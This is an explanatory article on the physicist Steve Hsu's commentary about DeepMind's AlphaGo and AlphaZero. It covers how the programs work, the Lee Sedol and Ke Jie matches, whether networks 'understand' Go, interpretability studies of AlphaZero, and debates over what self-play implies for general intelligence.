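# Steve Hsu on AlphaGo and AlphaZero

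## Steve Hsu and DeepMind's Go programs

Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who also writes and speaks about artificial intelligence, genetics and China. His subjects include AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Both play the board game Go, and AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi. AlphaGo beat the leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017, and its successors learned the game without human examples. Hsu took no part in that work.

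According to the biography on his podcast, Manifold, Hsu studied at Caltech and Berkeley, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard, and held posts at Yale and the University of Oregon before he moved to Michigan State, where he also served as senior vice president for research. His second field is the genetics of cognitive ability. He advised the Chinese sequencing company BGI, founded its Cognitive Genomics Lab, and later founded Genomic Prediction, which tests the DNA of embryos. The genetic work relies on machine learning, particularly compressed sensing, a technique for picking out the few DNA variants that matter from a very large number.

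Hsu's blog, Information Processing, has 206 posts filed under AI, 325 under genetics and 249 under China, alongside others on physics, finance and jiujitsu. That range is probably part of why a physicist's remarks on AI found readers. Some of those readers were specialists. When Hsu (2017) asked whether quantum computing was near a tipping point, he knew that people who worked in the field read the blog. He claimed no special authority on neural networks, saying that he had never worked on them but had gained a "quasi-subconscious understanding" of them at Caltech, where the physicist John Hopfield had made them a topic of conversation in the 1980s.

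### What Hsu expected before AlphaGo

Around 2015 Hsu set out his expectations for machine intelligence in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. Experts in a recent poll had predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2050 and superhuman intelligence less than 30 years later, but Hsu thought their confidence was "probably inflated". He argued that people underrate how hard intelligence is to make because they see it everywhere, and compared them to islanders who live among the wreckage of the Second World War and imagine that they could cast the steel themselves.

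The argument behind this treats AI as a search problem, because only a tiny fraction of the programs a computer could run would behave intelligently. Evolution found them by brute force, with trillions of organisms over billions of years. Hsu wrote that engineers might soon have hardware that could simulate a brain, but they had little idea where among the possible programs to look. The strength of this argument depends on how blind the search has to be. Evolution makes random changes and keeps what survives. The usual way of training a neural network calculates which direction of change would help for every adjustable number in it, so the scale of evolution's search is a poor guide to how much computation training needs.

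Hsu placed much of his hope in biology. Thousands of genetic variants each slightly influence cognitive ability, and he estimated that improving all of them at once would raise it by about 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. This extrapolation assumes that effects measured in ordinary people would keep adding up far beyond the ability of anyone who has ever lived. In his view, smarter people would then build smarter machines, which would speed up progress in genetics.

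He was more cautious about the neural networks of the day. They had recently passed human performance on narrow tasks such as recognising images, but he wrote that the trained networks were "mysterious to us" and that the field remained "an empirical black art". A researcher might get lucky and build something she could not understand, but he found it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension". The essay does not mention Go, but DeepMind's programs soon provided a test of that last claim.

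### Why Go had resisted computers

Go has short rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. By 2015 computers had long overtaken people at most other classic board games. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) lists noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. David Silver led the AlphaGo research, and Demis Hassabis is a founder of DeepMind.

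The chess programs relied on tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. If a player has about $b$ legal moves at each turn and a game lasts $d$ turns, it can go roughly $b^d$ ways. The usual estimates for chess are $b = 35$ and $d = 80$, which give a number with more than 120 digits. For Go they are $b = 250$ and $d = 150$, which give a number with about 360 digits. Agarwal points out that White has 20 possible first moves in chess, while the first player in Go has 361.

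Chess programs also stop searching before the end of the game. They look ahead some number of moves and score the position they have reached, and even a crude score based on the pieces left on the board works fairly well. Go has no comparable score because all stones are alike, and whether a group of them is strong or doomed may become clear only dozens of moves later. So a Go program had too many moves to examine and no good way to tell when it could stop.

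The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays many quick, partly random games to the end, counts how many each side wins, and focuses on the moves that do well. These programs reached strong amateur level, but progress then slowed. DeepMind said in its announcement that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years. Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, disagreed with that framing and called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". There had been earlier signs in two papers described in lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2017), a long-standing centre of computer Go. The papers, one by Clark and Storkey at Edinburgh and one from DeepMind, appeared within weeks of each other and showed that neural networks could predict human players'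 moves much better than older systems could.

### How the first AlphaGo worked

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with tree search, and DeepMind built it in four steps.

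**Imitating people.** The team began with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. They trained it on 30 million moves from games between strong human players, each time raising the probability of the move the human had chosen. The trained network predicted the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%, according to Google's own account, *AlphaGo*.

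**Self-play.** A network that copies people will also copy their mistakes. DeepMind therefore had the policy network play against earlier versions of itself and trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by success or failure. After each game, the procedure made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. It didn't identify which moves had decided the game, so a good move in a lost game counted as bad, but such errors cancelled out over a very large number of games. The new network won 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. Even so, Quanta Magazine puts its strength after these two stages at the level of a human amateur. It was still choosing moves without looking ahead.

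**Judging positions.** The third step was to train a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win from it. Judging positions was the problem that had held Go programs back the longest. DeepMind needed positions with known results, and self-play could supply any number of them. It used 30 million, each from a different game. Neighbouring positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games tended to memorise the games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* call the value network the first strong evaluation function for Go, something "previously thought impossible".

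**Search.** During a match AlphaGo put the parts together. It built a tree of possible continuations and ran through it many thousands of times. At each branching point it followed the move with the highest value of, roughly,

$$Q + c \cdot \frac{P}{1 + N}$$

where $Q$ is the average result the move has had so far in the search, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, and $c$ is a constant. A move that looks natural to the policy network gets early attention. As $N$ grows the second term shrinks, and the move has to justify itself by its results. When a run reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two opinions about it, the value network's estimate and the result of one fast game played out to the end, and passed that average back up to every move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried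 most often.

In the earlier formula, the policy network reduces $b$, because the search ignores most legal moves, and the value network reduces $d$, because the search can stop long before the end of the game. Deep Blue also searched and evaluated positions, but its programmers and chess advisers had largely written its evaluation function by hand, while AlphaGo's came from training.

In the search, DeepMind used the policy network from the first step, which imitated human moves, although the self-play version was the stronger player. The team said this was because human games suggest a variety of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed the network towards a single move. The AlphaGo of 2015 and 2016 therefore still depended on human games every time it chose a move.

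### The matches

AlphaGo first played other Go programs and won all but one of 500 games. In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, to its London office for a match that only a few spectators saw, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. AlphaGo won 5–0. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it announced the match alongside a paper in *Nature*.

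Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9, so beating him did not show how AlphaGo would do against the best players. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol of South Korea, a 9-dan professional widely considered the strongest player of the previous decade, and beat him 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game. In the second, AlphaGo's move 37 startled the professionals who were watching. The program's improvement since October does not seem to have come from more hardware. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, it used about the same computing power in both matches, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan, although *The Economist* gave higher figures for Seoul.

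Around New Year 2017, an anonymous player called Master appeared on Go websites and won all 60 of its games, many of them against top professionals. On 4 January, Hassabis revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Gu Li, one of the grandmasters it beat, wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" (Fortune, 2017). The games were fast, and Rémi Coulom, who develops Go programs, told Scientific American that a quick pace favours the computer, though he still expected the results to mostly carry over to slow tournament games.

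In May 2017 the version of AlphaGo known as Master played three full-length games in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, against Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world. Ke lost the first on 23 May by half a point, the smallest possible margin, as Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) reported. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning by any margin, so the program would give up points whenever that made the win safer, and the half-point result does not show that Ke came close to winning. He lost again on 25 May and resigned the third game on 27 May, losing the match 3–0. American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017) quotes him calling it "one of the greatest matches that I’ve had". DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

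In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis presented a version of AlphaGo that learned Go without any human games (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). In December, DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero, which generalised the method to other two-player games (*Truth From Zero*, 2017).

DeepMind improved its program several times in a little over two years. The team understood its training procedure and search very well, but it had no comparable account of how the trained networks judged a position. This counts against Hsu's doubt that a program can be improved systematically without deeper comprehension, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

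### Hsu's posts

Hsu's blog has ten posts under the label "Go", but the evidence for his view of AlphaGo itself starts only in May 2020, after all of these matches. Four dated posts bear on the subject:

- 15 April 2017, *History of Bayesian Neural Networks*: a recommendation of a talk, in which Hsu calls deep learning "quite empirical" and notes the lack of a theory of why it works.
- 8 December 2017, *Recursive Cortical Networks*: Hsu on a vision system inspired by neuroscience that learns from very little data, posted in the same week as the AlphaZero paper.
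- 8 August 2019: Hsu (2019), in *Manifold Episode #16*, introduces a conversation with John Schulman of OpenAI about language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do.
- 27 May 2020: Hsu (2020), in *David Silver on AlphaGo and AlphaZero (AI podcast)*, comments on an interview with Silver and asks whether anyone knows how AlphaGo plays, a point on which he says he had already "commented many times".

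## Whether a program understands Go when nobody can explain its play

Hsu had been writing about AlphaGo for more than three years by the time he commented on the Silver interview. On 24 May 2017, the day after Ke Jie lost the first game in Wuzhen, he was already making his main claim in a post called *AI knows best* (2017), where he wrote that people would have to learn to "trust the AI" without understanding why it is right. He compared this to telling his children that when they disagree with him, he is probably right. He always tries to give them his reasons, but he suspected that people might not follow even a detailed explanation of something like Go strategy. He wrote that AlphaGo's own builders would be "at a loss to explain exactly what is going on" inside its network. He published the passage again that July under the title *Probing deep networks* (2017).

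### The argument from the wiring diagram

Hsu set out the argument most fully in *Bobby Kasthuri & Brain Mapping*, a 2019 episode of his podcast Manifold. Kasthuri is a neuroscientist who wants to map every connection in a brain. He cuts the tissue into slices about 50 nanometres thick and images each one with an electron microscope. A cubic millimetre of mouse brain would produce about a million gigabytes of data. Hsu asked him to imagine that the map was finished, and offered AlphaGo as a case where every connection is already known.

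DeepMind's engineers know every connection in AlphaGo's networks and its strength, and they can calculate a network's next state from its current one. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for a mouse. The one complete wiring diagram that Kasthuri mentioned is of a worm with 302 neurons, and someone traced it by hand. But nobody can explain how AlphaGo plays from the millions of numbers that specify it, and Hsu asked where in all that there is "an understanding of the game Go."

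He thought the same about brains. Even with a perfect map of a brain and a perfect model of its activity, scientists might never find the place where it knows that rain at night makes the lawn wet. His blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) gave an example of human experts' play that was hard to explain, before a machine could beat them. It quoted a WIRED article about Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, who had measured how predictable players' moves are in a given local pattern of stones. The moves became more predictable as players got stronger, up to nearly professional level, and then less predictable. Harré did not know why, but his best guess was that the strongest players were using information from the rest of the board.

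Hsu concludes in the May 2020 post by citing Silver's remark that AI researchers had cared about Go because they generally agreed that a superhuman program would truly understand the game and have intuition for it. Such a program now existed, but Hsu still saw no way to point to either quality. He wrote that they were "still hidden in (spread throughout?)" the network, "and perhaps always will be".

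Hsu seems to think of an explanation as something much shorter than the thing it explains. When his co-host Corey Washington objected that nobody has a theory of the whole natural world either, and described animals finding food, mating and dying, Hsu replied that this was "a nice compressed description". Some systems may have no such description. Hsu's example in 2017 was genetics, where hundreds or thousands of genes act together on dozens of molecular pathways. He asked what could possibly count as an explanation of why one setting of the DNA works better than another.

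Washington thought the question was badly posed. He said biologists work with small theories that each cover a narrow range of phenomena, and he called a global theory of the brain a "fantasy". Kasthuri pointed out he predicts other people's behaviour all day, so in one sense he understands brains well enough without a map. Both replies apply to AlphaGo. A professional who can anticipate some of its moves, or say what a particular move is for, knows something about how it plays without looking at its parameters.

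Hsu also made both a weaker and a stronger claim about whether people can understand AlphaGo's network. On Manifold he said that nobody could open up AlphaGo and figure out the game of Go, "at least not easily". He accepted that researchers could try ablation, which means disabling or scrambling part of a network and checking what goes wrong, such as whether the program now plays badly only in the opening. He guessed that using this method to work out how AlphaGo represents the game might take a hundred years. By 2020 he was writing of an "irreducible complexity" that resists comprehension even when all the details are known. The lack of an explanation so far is decent evidence that the work is hard but much weaker evidence that it is impossible, and Hsu gives no separate argument for the stronger claim.

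### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 2020 post, Hsu adds in brackets that the question is "related to Searle's Chinese Room and other confusions". He does not develop the comparison.

The philosopher John Searle published the thought experiment in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes someone who knows only English sitting alone in a room, following English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. The instructions are so good that people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too follows rules about symbols without knowing what they mean. He concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

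The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces Searle's argument to two claims, that brains cause minds and that "syntax doesn’t suffice for semantics". Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded more broadly that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

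The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions, putting the whole system inside one head, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question, since a person who had memorised the instructions might contain an understanding of Chinese that he could not report in English.

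Hsu's engineer and Searle's man in the room both have the complete rules but cannot find the understanding in them. Searle concludes that it isn't there, whereas Hsu suggests that it is spread through the network. The comparison with brains supports Hsu's view, because people understand things even though nobody can point to the understanding in a map of neurons. Failing to find it by inspection therefore proves very little. Searle could accept all of this, because his claim was that brains have causal powers that no program has. AlphaGo's results are not evidence for or against that claim.

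Searle's point about meaning loses some of its force in Go, because a stone, unlike the Chinese word for rice, doesn't refer to anything. Most of what there is to know about a position is who can win from it and how, and AlphaGo judges that better than any person. Quanta Magazine wrote in March 2016 that AlphaGo's developers had found a way of "bottling" something very like a player's intuitive sense of the board. If intuition means judging well without working through every continuation, that seems right, whatever one thinks of Searle's argument.

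### Move 37

The most famous evidence comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. On move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Textbooks advised against this so early in the game because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), published during the match, reports that Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the game, took the move for a transmission error. Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017) quotes Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in October 2015: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move."

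AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance that a human would play this move at about 1 in 10,000. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, quotes Silver as saying that AlphaGo discovered the move "through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Introspection" seems too strong a word for a tree search that chose an unlikely move, presumably because the continuations after it kept scoring well.

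The mechanics of the choice are fairly clear, and it can also be explained in Go terms. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* explains that the stone also had influence towards the centre and the top of the board. Lee felt he had to defend the top, and in the closing phase AlphaGo forced him back two rows from the line he could otherwise have held. Neither account explains why AlphaGo's value network rated the resulting positions so highly when generations of professionals had not.

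The move did not win the game by itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and he later had only a minute for each move. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage throughout that last phase. When the commentators' evaluation differs from the program's, no stronger human player can settle which is right. Hsu had this situation in mind when he wrote about trusting the AI.

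In the interview that Hsu wrote about in 2020, Silver gave two examples from the Lee match that bear on whether AlphaGo has intuition and creativity. By Hsu's account, AlphaGo overturned textbook theory that experts had accepted for perhaps centuries, and it surprised Lee by aggressively invading territory late in a game.

### The return as Master

Hsu reacted more strongly to the 60 online games that AlphaGo won as Master around New Year 2017. *AlphaGo BetaGo returns* (2017) mostly quotes Fortune and the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Master made moves that looked foolish until their point became clear many turns later. Hsu himself comments that the world was watching the psychological shock of a species meeting "an alien and superior intelligence" for the first time.

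He then refers readers to an old story about two chess masters, Edward Lasker and the world champion Emanuel Lasker. A friend told them that a Japanese mathematician passing through Berlin would give them a handicap of nine stones. Emanuel said that was impossible. He had studied Go for a year, and "I know I understood what they were doing." The mathematician, who held only the lowest black-belt rank, answered their deepest combinations in a fraction of a second and beat them badly. The story suits Hsu's purpose because Emanuel sincerely felt that he understood the game, and that feeling was almost no evidence of how well he played it.

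The post also includes what Ke Jie wrote on the Chinese social network Weibo after losing to Master. Ke said that humanity had spent thousands of years improving its tactics, and that computers now showed humans were completely wrong. He went as far as to say that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Hsu quoted the remark again that May, next to Ke's comment that AlphaGo had become "like a god of Go".

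Ke was saying that human theory is mistaken, which doesn't mean that people cannot understand the corrections. In the same article that Hsu quoted in May, Ke planned to use the software as a teacher. Professionals had already started to do so. The American Go Association's *Ke Jie* (2017) reports that Ke tried an invasion similar to one from the Master games. The original invasion had been unheard of before those games and was among the hardest moves to understand, and players had spent the previous weeks working out their own interpretations of it. Stephanie Yin, a professional, called AlphaGo "a teacher for all of us". Google DeepMind (2017) also said that the Master games had influenced many leading professionals, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

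By 2020, Hsu agreed that AlphaZero had considerably advanced human understanding of strategy in both chess and Go. This is in slight tension with what he says about irreducible complexity in the same post, but the two can both be true if people can learn a great deal about Go from a program's moves while learning almost nothing about the network that produced them.

### Looking inside AlphaZero

At first, people could judge what these programs understood only from their moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, argued that what AlphaGo Zero had learned was entirely implicit and that people could extract it only by playing against the machine. Two studies of AlphaZero, both on chess and both published after Hsu's 2020 post, show that this is too pessimistic.

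In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network with a method called probing. Take a concept that can be expressed as a number $c$ for each position, such as how much better one side's pieces are than the other's. Feed many positions to the network and record its internal activity at some layer as a list of numbers $z$. Then look for fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

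$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

as close as possible to $c$, and check the result on positions that played no part in the fitting. If the prediction is good, the network carries information about the concept in a form that a very simple calculation can read off.

McGrath and colleagues could predict many human concepts accurately this way, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for resembling people. When they followed the network through training, many of the concepts became predictable at around the same time as its knowledge of openings developed rapidly, which suggests that it acquired a lot of chess knowledge in a short period. The accuracy of these predictions counts against the strong version of Hsu's claim, because it means a researcher can find a concept even when it is spread over a great many numbers in the network.

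A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept when it chooses a move, because the information might be a by-product of something else. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, notes that researchers still debate what good probing accuracy means. Probing also finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for, so it could not have found the ones that made Ke Jie doubt thousands of years of theory.

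In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. They first compared its games with human games and found features that the human games lacked. They then searched the network for concepts without naming any in advance, using its training history to select complex positions for the search. To test whether people could learn these concepts, they had four of the world's top grandmasters attempt some positions as a baseline, study examples of AlphaZero playing each concept, and then attempt further positions. All four did better than their baseline.

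That directly answers Hsu's worry that people might not follow an explanation even if they had one. But the experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time, found only a subset of the possible concepts, and note that a single plan may combine several. The grandmasters learned from examples, so a player could improve without being able to put the idea into words. They were also some of the best chess players alive, and Hsu's remark about trusting the AI may still hold for nearly everyone else.

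Researchers have continued to find recognisable structure in other kinds of network. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes networks in which the days of the week form a circle and genetic data yields the tree of life. Such results suggest that "irreducible" is the wrong word, though much remains unexplained. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), the physicist Ganguli still writes of AI in general that "we hardly understand how it works".

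*Challenge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a demanding test for Go, which is to know everything the best Go program knows about the game. Teaching four grandmasters some of one chess program's concepts falls far short of that, and Hsu's guess of a hundred years was for something close to meeting the full test.

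## What self-play shows about general intelligence

DeepMind could describe exactly how AlphaGo Zero learned Go, though nobody could fully describe what it had learned. The procedure is short and uses no human games. A week after DeepMind published it in October 2017, Hsu wrote that great things seemed certain to come soon. Whether we can learn much from the result about intelligence outside games depends on what the procedure requires.

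### The training loop

The first AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For a position $s$ it returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$ between −1 and 1, which forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is. Its parameters $\theta$ start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats three steps:

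1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search guided by the current network and counts how often the search tried each move. Each move's share of the tries gives a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from that list.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in games that allow it, 0 for a draw.
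3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that in each position $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. Later games use the adjusted network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

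The first term is large when the forecast of the winner was wrong, and the second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The third mildly penalizes large parameters.

Inside the search, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + k \, p_a \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_a}$$

This rule is nearly the same as the one in the first AlphaGo. $Q_a$ is again the move's average result, $k$ is a constant, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, and $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The $\sqrt{N}$ slowly raises the priority of moves that the search has rarely tried.

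Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made nine tries, and $k = 1$:

| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.525 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.05 |

The search tries B next, although the network gave A twice the probability. If the counts after 100 tries are 30, 65 and 5, then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), and training raises the network's probability for B. The second term of the loss starts at 1.05 and would fall to 0.79 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network forecasts 0.2 and the player wins, the first term adds $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$.

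The search usually gives better probabilities than the network alone because it looks several moves ahead. Near the end of a game, it reaches finished positions, which the rules score directly. These reliable results improve the network's judgement of late positions, then of progressively earlier ones. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, calls this a bootstrap: anyone who can use computing time to get better judgements, and can learn from them, can repeat the process from a higher level.

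The first AlphaGo's self-play made all of the loser's moves less probable, including the good ones. The loop also fixes this flaw, because the search supplies a target for every move, whoever wins. It is less clear why one network can learn so much of what the search finds. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026 that he had always found it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep search.

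AlphaZero uses the same loop without the parts specific to Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did without it. AlphaZero also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it won 55% of its games against the old one. DeepMind used the same method with almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, but it trained a separate network for each, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go.

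### The results and the Stockfish dispute

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48. The blog post *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which summarises DeepMind's paper, describes the new program's simplicity as its most surprising feature. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

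AlphaZero's best-known opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which scores positions using features that people designed and tuned. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000. In 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, with 25 of its wins coming as white. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with two draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games in that time.

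Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Stockfish was designed to save time for difficult positions, but it could not do so because each side had exactly one minute per move. It had 64 processing threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Tord Romstad, one of its developers, said this was far too little memory and that the version of Stockfish used was a year old. ChessBase, a chess news site, also questioned whether the comparison was fair.

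DeepMind answered in *Science* in December 2018 with *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave Stockfish the hardware setup of the computer chess championship, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it still came out ahead with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

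The critics were right to question the size of the margin. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and a little over 57% in the second, although longer thinking time probably also produces more draws. The hardware is hard to compare because Stockfish could not use TPUs. These objections matter little for the question of generality, because even a tie with Stockfish, after nine hours of training from random play, would have shown that the method was not limited to Go.

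### What Hsu concluded

Hsu posted his reaction to AlphaGo Zero on 25 October 2017, under the heading *AlphaGo Zero: algorithms over data and compute*. He called its rapid progress from random play "rather amazing", but thought people should perhaps get used to such things, because deep neural networks can learn almost any mathematical function and the process of training them is "(close to) convex".

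A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the best solution. Neural network training is not strictly convex, but experience supports the weaker claim that it rarely gets stuck somewhere bad. In the 2020 post, Hsu relays Silver's explanation that many researchers once feared it would because they relied on intuitions from low dimensions. A valley in an ordinary landscape can have no way out, but with millions of parameters there is nearly always some direction that still leads down.

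Both of Hsu's reasons are about whether a network can represent the right function and whether training can find it, not where the training signal comes from. In Go, the rules provide that signal automatically after every game.

Hsu then turned to the well-known puzzle of how babies learn language, intuitive physics and theory of mind from so little data. He found AlphaGo Zero "highly suggestive in this context" because "the right algorithms make a huge difference." But the program is poor evidence about how anyone learns from little experience. It used no human data, but it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

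The "compute" in Hsu's heading also needs correcting. He called the program extremely efficient because it ran on four TPUs, but it used those only to play a match. Training needs far more hardware, and AlphaZero's took 5,000 TPUs. Hsu's point about algorithms is better supported. Jang says that KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released while working at the trading firm Jane Street, cut the computation needed to train a strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

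Hsu did not use the term AGI in the AlphaGo Zero post, and he gave no field or date for the "great things" in his closing line, so it would be too strong to say he saw signs of AGI in these results. He was more specific about language that year. In *The Future of Thought, via Thought Vectors* (February 2017), he discussed networks that turn sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. He thought roughly 1,000 numbers might be enough to represent the concepts people think with. He called this "one of the most promising directions in AI" and expected significant progress in five to ten years. He returned to the idea in *The Vector Institute* (2017), less than a month before the AlphaGo Zero post. If in 2017 he expected general ability to come from any area of AI, language seems a better guess than Go.

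### Stronger and weaker readings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, drew a much stronger conclusion in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. "Foom" is his word for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far beyond human ability. In 2008 he had debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to come from many pieces of knowledge and specialised tools built up by many companies, with no single system suddenly pulling ahead.

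Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. DeepMind's program got stronger when it stopped using any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Computer Go had also gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. He inferred that a simpler and better architecture could be enough to cause a very fast jump in ability.

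In *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Edward Tsang took the opposite view. He granted that AlphaGo had achieved a lot but wrote that it had "only made a small step towards AGI". He first published the piece after the Ke Jie match and kept this verdict when he updated it in February 2018, after AlphaGo Zero had learned to play without human games.

The main reason to side with Tsang is that a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner. The rules let a computer simulate millions of games quickly and accurately, and the result of each game gives it a score without anyone having to judge. Most useful work lacks at least one of these advantages. A doctor can't try a thousand treatments on the same patient and keep the best, and no fixed rule determines which of two essays is better. Human knowledge is much more useful in such cases, because a program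 can't easily rediscover it. So Yudkowsky's evidence shows how quickly ability can grow where practice takes very little time or money, but it bears much less on Hanson's claim, which was about the whole economy.

Other supposed limits of the method turned out to matter less. On 3 December 2017, *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* argued that Go was a lucky case because it suits convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image or board. Two days later, the AlphaZero paper reported that DeepMind had succeeded in chess with the same type of network, although a queen can cross the whole board in one move and what a pawn can do depends on where it stands.

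### Holes that self-play left

A program can beat every opponent it meets and still play some positions very badly. *Truth From Zero* therefore asked how AlphaZero would compare with perfect play, a harder standard than beating Stockfish. DeepMind already knew that AlphaGo fell short of perfect play. By Hsu's account of the 2020 interview, Silver said that the program had "holes" that appeared in roughly one game in five. Before the Lee match, he had correctly predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game because of them. DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to remove these holes, but also to create a program that learned without expert examples.

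Self-play can fail to correct a program's mistakes because its opponent is a copy of itself, with the same blind spots. If neither side ever detects that a group of stones is in danger, the games contain no losses to learn from. There was still good reason to hope that self-play would help, since the copy may happen to find a way to exploit a mistake, and the resulting losses will correct the network.

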